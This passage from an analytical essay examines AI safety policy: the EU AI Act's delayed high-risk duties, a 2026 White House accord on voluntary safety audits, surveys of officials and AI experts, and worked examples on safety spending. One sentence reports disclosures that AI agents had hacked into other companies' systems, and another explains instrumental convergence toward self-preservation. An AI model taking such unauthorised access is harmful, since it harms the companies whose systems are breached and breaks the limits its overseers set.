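It is much less convincing as a defence of the delay. If the high-risk duties protect people, then someone wrongly rejected by a recruitment system in the spring of 2027 will lack protection she would have had under the original timetable. The Commission's best answer is that the duties would have protected her very little without standards to follow or authorities to enforce them. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, thought the delay was inevitable because the original deadline was practically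 impossible to meet.

Even so, the delay may have lasting effects. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems are treated separately. A company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the old dates. The new dates are also fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will face the same difficulty in December 2027.

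The same regulation that loosened some EU rules also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. It gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers to investigate and fine companies, and it leaves the duties on developers of general-purpose models in place. Lawmakers evidently did not regard all safety rules as obstacles to growth.

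Some critics wanted the changes to the Act to go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU accepted the competitiveness argument in its wording but mainly gave itself more time.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 tries to improve safety without imposing any restriction on AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

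- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the whole process.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text allows for the possibility that governments will later turn the measures into law.

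Officials described greater confidence in AI as the benefit. They do not seem to have mentioned any drawback, and the terms that Hindustan Times and Yeni Şafak describe don't require a company to delay or withhold a model, whatever its auditors find. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

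The accord makes most sense if safety serves the companies' own interests, because the government may not need to threaten anyone if an unsafe product ruins its maker. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". But the accord would be unnecessary if the companies' interests were perfectly aligned with the public's.

After the breakthrough in the earlier example, the two competing developers would both gain from a voluntary agreement to be cautious, which would give them 48 points each instead of 44. But a developer that broke the agreement while its rival kept it could expect 50.4 points, so an agreement with no penalty for breaking it would probably not last.

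An external audit could supply the penalty. Suppose a bad report loses a hasty developer customers worth 3 points. If the rival is cautious, breaking the promise would bring 47.4 points, compared with 48 for keeping it. If the rival is hasty, being hasty too would bring 41, compared with 41.3 for staying cautious. Caution would then be the better choice whatever the rival does, even though no law requires it. This depends on customers seeing the auditor's report and caring about it, but the accord as described sends the outside evaluators' reports to a committee of the company's own board.

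The accord's drafters also don't seem to believe that more capable models are automatically safer, since they want companies to monitor model capabilities that could pose cyber, biological and chemical risks. They may have had in mind recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump also said he was considering a committee of about ten people to oversee AI safety, but at the time he had not named any members or explained how it would work.

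### Public statements and private belief

Public statements are weak evidence of what politicians believe, because politicians have other reasons for making them. The US joined the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, and less than nine months later its vice president told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about safety. The change of government would explain this shift better than anything about AI systems in those months, and some of the officials involved may not have changed their minds at all.

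Vance also had an interest in persuading his audience, because he wanted Europe to regulate American technology companies less. In the same speech he complained that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on them. He would have said that regulation destroys innovation whether he was certain of it or merely found it useful. European officials had passed the AI Act only two years earlier and could hardly call it a mistake, so Virkkunen would probably have denied backing down in any case.

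Decisions are better evidence because they have consequences, but they can be just as hard to interpret. An official could have supported the EU's delay because she thought safety rules hold companies back, thought these rules would not work without standards, or wanted to end a dispute. TRT World notes reports that American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules and that the US government had also raised concerns.

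Name changes are even more ambiguous. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which Richards sees as a sign that other countries also want to change how they talk about AI. It could equally mean that the British government had become more worried about crime and hostile states, and so had changed which kind of safety it cared about.

### A survey of local officials

Surveys can get closer to what officials privately believe, since respondents have no audience to persuade. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The non-profit CivicPulse drew random samples of officials from counties, towns and other local governments with more than 1,000 residents. The main text gives no response rate, and Hatz and colleagues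 acknowledge that the officials who took part may differ from those who did not.

Support for regulation rose sharply between the two surveys, especially among Republicans.

| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Many local officials were hopeful about innovation and also wanted safety rules. Across both years, 62% expected AI to increase innovation in the US between 2025 and 2050, and 72% thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw a random subset of the questions, so the two figures come from partly different people. But if both hold for local officials in general, at least a third must have held both views.

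Like AP-NORC's importance ratings, these answers don't show whether officials saw a conflict between the two, because the survey asked about each separately. It also didn't ask whether capability and safety move together, or how much innovation officials would give up for safety. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI, which asked 690 local officials about adopting particular technologies, such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery.

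The results are a good reason not to infer officials' beliefs about AI from their views on regulation. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI, but Democrats were considerably more supportive of regulating it. A Republican who opposed a safety law may have been as worried about AI as a Democrat who supported it, and may have opposed the law because he distrusted regulation in general.

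The change over time supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Support for regulation rose by 18 percentage points, while expectations about specific effects, such as those on jobs, surveillance and innovation, did not change significantly. But the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. That question was also part of an experiment, which may have influenced some of the answers. The two surveys involved different people, so they can't show whether the same officials who became more pessimistic also became more supportive of regulation.

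More than half of these officials said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Their beliefs may have been no firmer than those of their voters.

Officials with more power over AI might answer differently. The elite group in the seven-country experiment preferred safety less strongly than other people did, but few of its members had probably held public office.

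## Whether these beliefs distort judgements about safety spending

People may favour spending too little on AI safety if they expect AI to become safer automatically as it becomes more capable, or if they overestimate how much safety work slows progress. They may favour spending too much if they dislike AI and therefore overestimate its risks. There is little direct evidence that any of this happens, because researchers have mostly asked people what they believe, not how they would spend a budget.

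### One safety programme, three decisions

Suppose a serious AI failure would cost $100 billion, and a $3 billion safety programme would halve whatever risk of failure remained. The programme's expected benefit is half that risk multiplied by $100 billion. Three people with different beliefs have to decide whether to pay for it.

| | Risk without the programme | Value of the programme | Cost, as they see it | Decision |
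|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10% | $5 billion | $3 billion | Accept |
| David | 4%, because he expects capability alone to make AI safer | $2 billion | $3 billion | Refuse |
| Ella | 10% | $5 billion | $7 billion, including $4 billion of lost progress | Refuse |

All three reason consistently, so if David or Ella is making a mistake, it is in what they believe. David is right to refuse if greater capability really will cut the risk to 4%, and Ella is right if the programme would cost $4 billion in lost progress.

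A false belief doesn't always lead to a bad decision. At a price of $3 billion, the programme is worth buying whenever the risk is above 6%. If the true risk were 10% and David had put it at 7%, he would have underestimated it but still been right to accept the programme. Ella's belief leads her to the wrong decision only if the true loss of progress is below $2 billion.

People who dislike AI could also overspend on safety. Suppose the true risk is 4%, but Frank puts it at 10% because he dislikes AI. He would pay $3 billion for a programme worth $2 billion. His dislike could also make him think little progress was at stake, through the affect heuristic, which would give him a second reason to pay.

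Disliking AI may not make people support more safety spending, though. Frank might prefer to stop the technology, or regard a publicly funded safety programme as a subsidy for companies he distrusts. He would then support less safety spending than Carla, despite judging the risk just as high.

David's refusal also depends on what the programme does. Suppose the 10% risk is 6 percentage points from accidents and 4 from misuse. David expects capability to eliminate the accident risk, and the programme would eliminate the misuse risk. He and Carla would both value the programme at $4 billion and accept it. His belief does no harm here, even if it is false, because the programme targets a risk he doesn't expect capability to remove. The belief is more likely to distort spending when people apply it to safety as a whole.

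### Other reasons for spending little

Low spending on safety is not in itself evidence that anyone thinks like David. A company that would bear only $20 billion of the $100 billion loss would value the programme at $1 billion and refuse it, even if all its managers agreed with Carla about the risk. Competition can also hold spending down, as in the safety-performance trade-off model.

People can also underestimate risk for reasons unrelated to capability. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews many biases that could skew resources in either direction. One is a tendency to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. The paper cites an experiment that let people bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven attempts from a bag with 10% red marbles, or on drawing red all seven times from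 a bag with 90%. People consistently chose the second bet, although it has a 48% chance of winning and the first has a 52% chance.

Something similar could happen with AI. If a system can fail in five independent ways, each with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6%. Someone who thinks of only two of them will put the risk at just under 4% and refuse the programme, as David does. Anyone who saw only the two refusals could not tell them apart, but David needs evidence about how capability affects safety, while the other person needs a longer list of dangers.

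Davies and Roy-Stang warn that a run of good results can hide the risk of a rare disaster, so that investors and governments aren't cautious enough. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, ten years will pass without one 82% of the time, so ten good years of increasingly capable AI would be fairly weak evidence that capability brings safety. They also suggest that people may come to believe products are safe because companies keep saying so. These are predictions, and they don't measure whether the biases change anyone's spending, but they propose studying whether people's perceptions of AI affect how likely they are to donate to AI safety or vote for politicians who prioritize it.

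### Whether people assume that safeguards exist

Some people may be unwilling to pay for safety because they assume that somebody else already has. The best evidence for this assumption comes from an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), though its safeguards protect the AI rather than people. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel. They then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

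One group learned nothing more. A second group read that the company had safeguards and norms to make painful experiences less likely for the AI, and a third read that it had none. The table shows average support among 479 AI researchers and 703 members of the American public. (The main text states that the public skipped the experimental part of the survey, but the supplement reports results for both samples.)

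| | Nothing about safeguards | Safeguards in place | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.60 |
| Public | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.70 |

With the two samples combined, support was about 0.90 points lower when participants read that there were no safeguards than when they read nothing about safeguards. Telling them that safeguards were in place made no significant difference. We would expect this if most participants already assumed that the company had safeguards.

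The averages allow a rough estimate of how strongly people who read nothing about safeguards would have to assume that safeguards existed. If support depended only on how likely people thought safeguards were, and rose steadily with that likelihood, the researchers in this group answered as if they were about 98% sure of them, and the public as if they were about 78% sure. The public's figure is very uncertain, because chance could easily have produced their small gain in support from reading that safeguards existed.

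But the results have another plausible explanation. People who read nothing about safeguards may not have thought about the AI's pain. Reading that the company had done nothing to prevent it would have made them worry about it and reduced their support. Reading that the company had taken precautions would have raised the same worry and then relieved it, leaving support roughly unchanged. Dreksler and colleagues could separate the two explanations by adding a fourth group who read that the AI might suffer but read nothing about safeguards. If support in that group stayed high, people probably do assume that safeguards exist.

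The assumption may not extend from an AI's pain to the safety of people. If it does, it could reduce spending even among those who judge the original risk correctly. Suppose Carla believes that the developer has already bought one $3 billion programme, which has cut the risk from 10% to 5%. A second programme at the same price that halves the remaining risk would be worth only $2.5 billion to her, so she would refuse it. If the developer has in fact bought nothing, she has turned down a programme worth $5 billion. She could make this mistake about the developer's behaviour even if she believes that capability makes AI more dangerous.

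In the same survey, 85% of the public and 68% of the researchers agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, though the statement didn't specify against what. People can want safeguards today and also assume that they will exist in ten years, so their support for safeguards in principle may be a poor guide to whether they would notice that a particular project lacked them.

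### What AI researchers think of safety work

AI researchers mostly say that safety deserves more attention, and few call it a hindrance. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 68% said that AI safety should have higher priority than it did at the time. The question did not include a cost, so the answers don't show what they would have cut to pay for it.

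In a similar survey in 2016, the figure was 47%, but that survey defined safety research differently, and the difference bears directly on David's belief. The 2016 definition covered only work aimed mainly at reducing risks "beyond what is already accomplished for those goals by increasing AI system capabilities". Respondents therefore read that increasing capabilities brings some safety, and were asked only about work that goes further. The 2019 definition covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A good deal of this work also makes a product more useful, so it is easier to support. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the different definitions may explain the increase.

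Researchers also placed slightly more importance than the American public on preventing failures of critical AI systems, and less on making sure that AI systems are aligned with human values. The two groups could therefore divide a safety budget differently even if they wanted the same total.

A later and much smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about both beliefs that could lead to too little spending. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The table shows how many agreed with some of the statements.

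| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
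| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

These experts were much more likely to doubt the danger than to complain that safety work slows progress and wastes time. If any of them would spend too little on safety, the reason seems more likely to be David's, a low estimate of the risk, than Ella's. But the last statement combines two claims, that safety work slows progress and that it wastes time. Experts who think it slows progress but is worth it would have to disagree with the second claim, so the 17% may understate how many see a trade-off.

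The experts also doubt the danger for different reasons than Myers and Everett's participants. The participants expected a more intelligent AI to care more about acting well, while experts who call future AI a tool without goals don't expect it to care about anything. One of them wrote that today's language models have broad understanding but no intrinsic motivations. An expert and a member of the public could therefore both refuse to pay for safety because they think the risk is low, yet disagree about what AI is like.

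Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research accounts for some of the doubt. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their final goals, were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation may run the other way if people who already worry about AI choose to read about safety. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted responded, and those interested in safety may have been more willing to take part. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to.

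### Whether reading about AI changes these beliefs

If beliefs do distort spending, it matters how easily they change. People may misjudge AI because journalists and companies describe it as if it were human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 American adults in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of the participants read one of two versions of articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

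Participants answered questions before and after reading, including some on how far testing an AI system can prevent harm. The human-like wording made little or no difference to their confidence in testing or to most of their other views. These results give no sign that rewording articles about AI would change how much people are willing to rely on safety tests, though a single reading session can't show the effect of years of such language.

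Another 97 people became less confident in safety testing after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 37, which is very strong evidence of a change. However, the questions about testing were different before and after the articles, and every participant answered the same two sets in the same order. If people tend to be more pessimistic about the second set, the articles didn't cause all of the fall. A better test would have compared the fall with the change among people who read the neutral articles. The question about AI's overall effect on society doesn't have this problem, because it was the same both times, and those answers became much more negative.

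People who lose confidence in testing could become less supportive of safety spending even if they are more worried. Suppose Carla reads such articles and now thinks the programme would remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half. At a risk of 10%, the programme would be worth $2 billion to her, and she would refuse. If the articles also persuaded her that the risk was 20%, it would be worth $4 billion, and she would accept. Campaigners who publicise the dangers of AI may therefore also need to explain what could be done about them. Hou and colleagues didn't measure which effect is larger, and their evidence on whether the articles increased fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

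Experts may be harder to persuade. Field asked some of his respondents to read a short warning about advanced AI and others to read a short news story that didn't mention extinction. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the two kinds of risk don't compete for people's concern. It is much weaker evidence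 about spending, because money spent on one problem can't also be spent on the other, even if people worry more about both.

### How much people should pay and how much they would

Judging whether a safety budget is too small requires an estimate of the right size. The economist Charles Jones attempts one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starting from what people already give up to reduce their risk of dying. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI could be justified, even for people who give no weight to future generations.

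As in the example, the answer depends on how large people believe the risk is and how much of it they believe spending can remove. If the risk were 0.4% instead of 1%, avoiding it would be worth $40,000 per person. If spending could remove only a tenth of a 1% risk, that reduction would be worth $10,000 per person. Someone who thinks capability will bring safety by itself can accept all of Jones's reasoning and still favour a small budget. His calculation also shows what informed people ought to pay by their own standards, not what anyone would actually agree to pay.

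Economists often estimate how much people would pay for something by asking them, but the answers can depend very little on how much they would get. In an American study, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

If people think about AI risk in this way, false beliefs may distort spending less than the example suggests. David might offer as much to halve a 4% risk as Carla offers to halve a 10% risk, because both are expressing how strongly they feel about safe AI. They could still spend far too much or too little, but correcting David's belief wouldn't help. Any study of willingness to pay for AI safety should offer different reductions in risk to different groups and check whether those offered larger reductions would pay more. If they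 would not, the amounts are poor evidence of how they value safety.

### An experiment with a budget

The most direct test would change what people believe about capability and safety, and then measure how they divide a budget. Researchers could ask participants to allocate $100 million of public money between making an AI system more capable, making it safer and running hospitals. The hospitals matter because otherwise anyone who dislikes AI would have nowhere else to put the money. Before deciding, participants would read one of three reports at random:

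- The system has become twice as capable, and independent tests show that it is also safer.
- The system has become twice as capable, and independent tests show that it is no safer.
- The system has become twice as capable. The report says nothing about safety.

Suppose people give safety $20 million on average after reading the first report and $40 million after the second. If they give $25 million after the third, they are acting almost as if they had read that the system was safer, and David's belief is probably reducing what they spend. If they give $38 million, the belief has little effect on their spending, even if they express it in surveys.

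The same design could test the other two routes. Researchers could test Ella's by varying what participants read about delay, as in the experiment proposed earlier for safety rules. They could test Frank's by telling some participants something unpleasant about AI that has no bearing on its risks, such as that it has produced a lot of bad music. If those participants then spent more on safety than the others, feelings about AI would be affecting their budgets. In each case, the researchers would also need to ask about the risk of failure, the expected delay and how much the money would help. Half the participants should answer these questions after dividing the budget, in case the questions prompt people to think about safety.

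The sample would have to be fairly large. If the share people give to safety typically varies by about 20 percentage points from one person to the next, detecting an average difference of 3 points between two groups would take around 700 people in each.

This experiment could show that beliefs change spending, but not that they make it worse, because nobody knows the true risks. Researchers could test whether they make it worse with a game in which the odds are known. Each player would run an imaginary company, receive exact figures for how each dollar changes the chance of a failure, and earn real money based on the result. Half would read that the company makes AI systems, and half that it makes an unnamed machine with identical odds, so the best budget would be the same for both groups. If the players with the AI company spent less on safety and earned less as a result, they would be letting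 their beliefs about AI override the figures they were given.

Officials and company managers should play too. They may be more used to working from figures than most people, but they also have firmer views about AI, and it is hard to guess which would affect their spending more.
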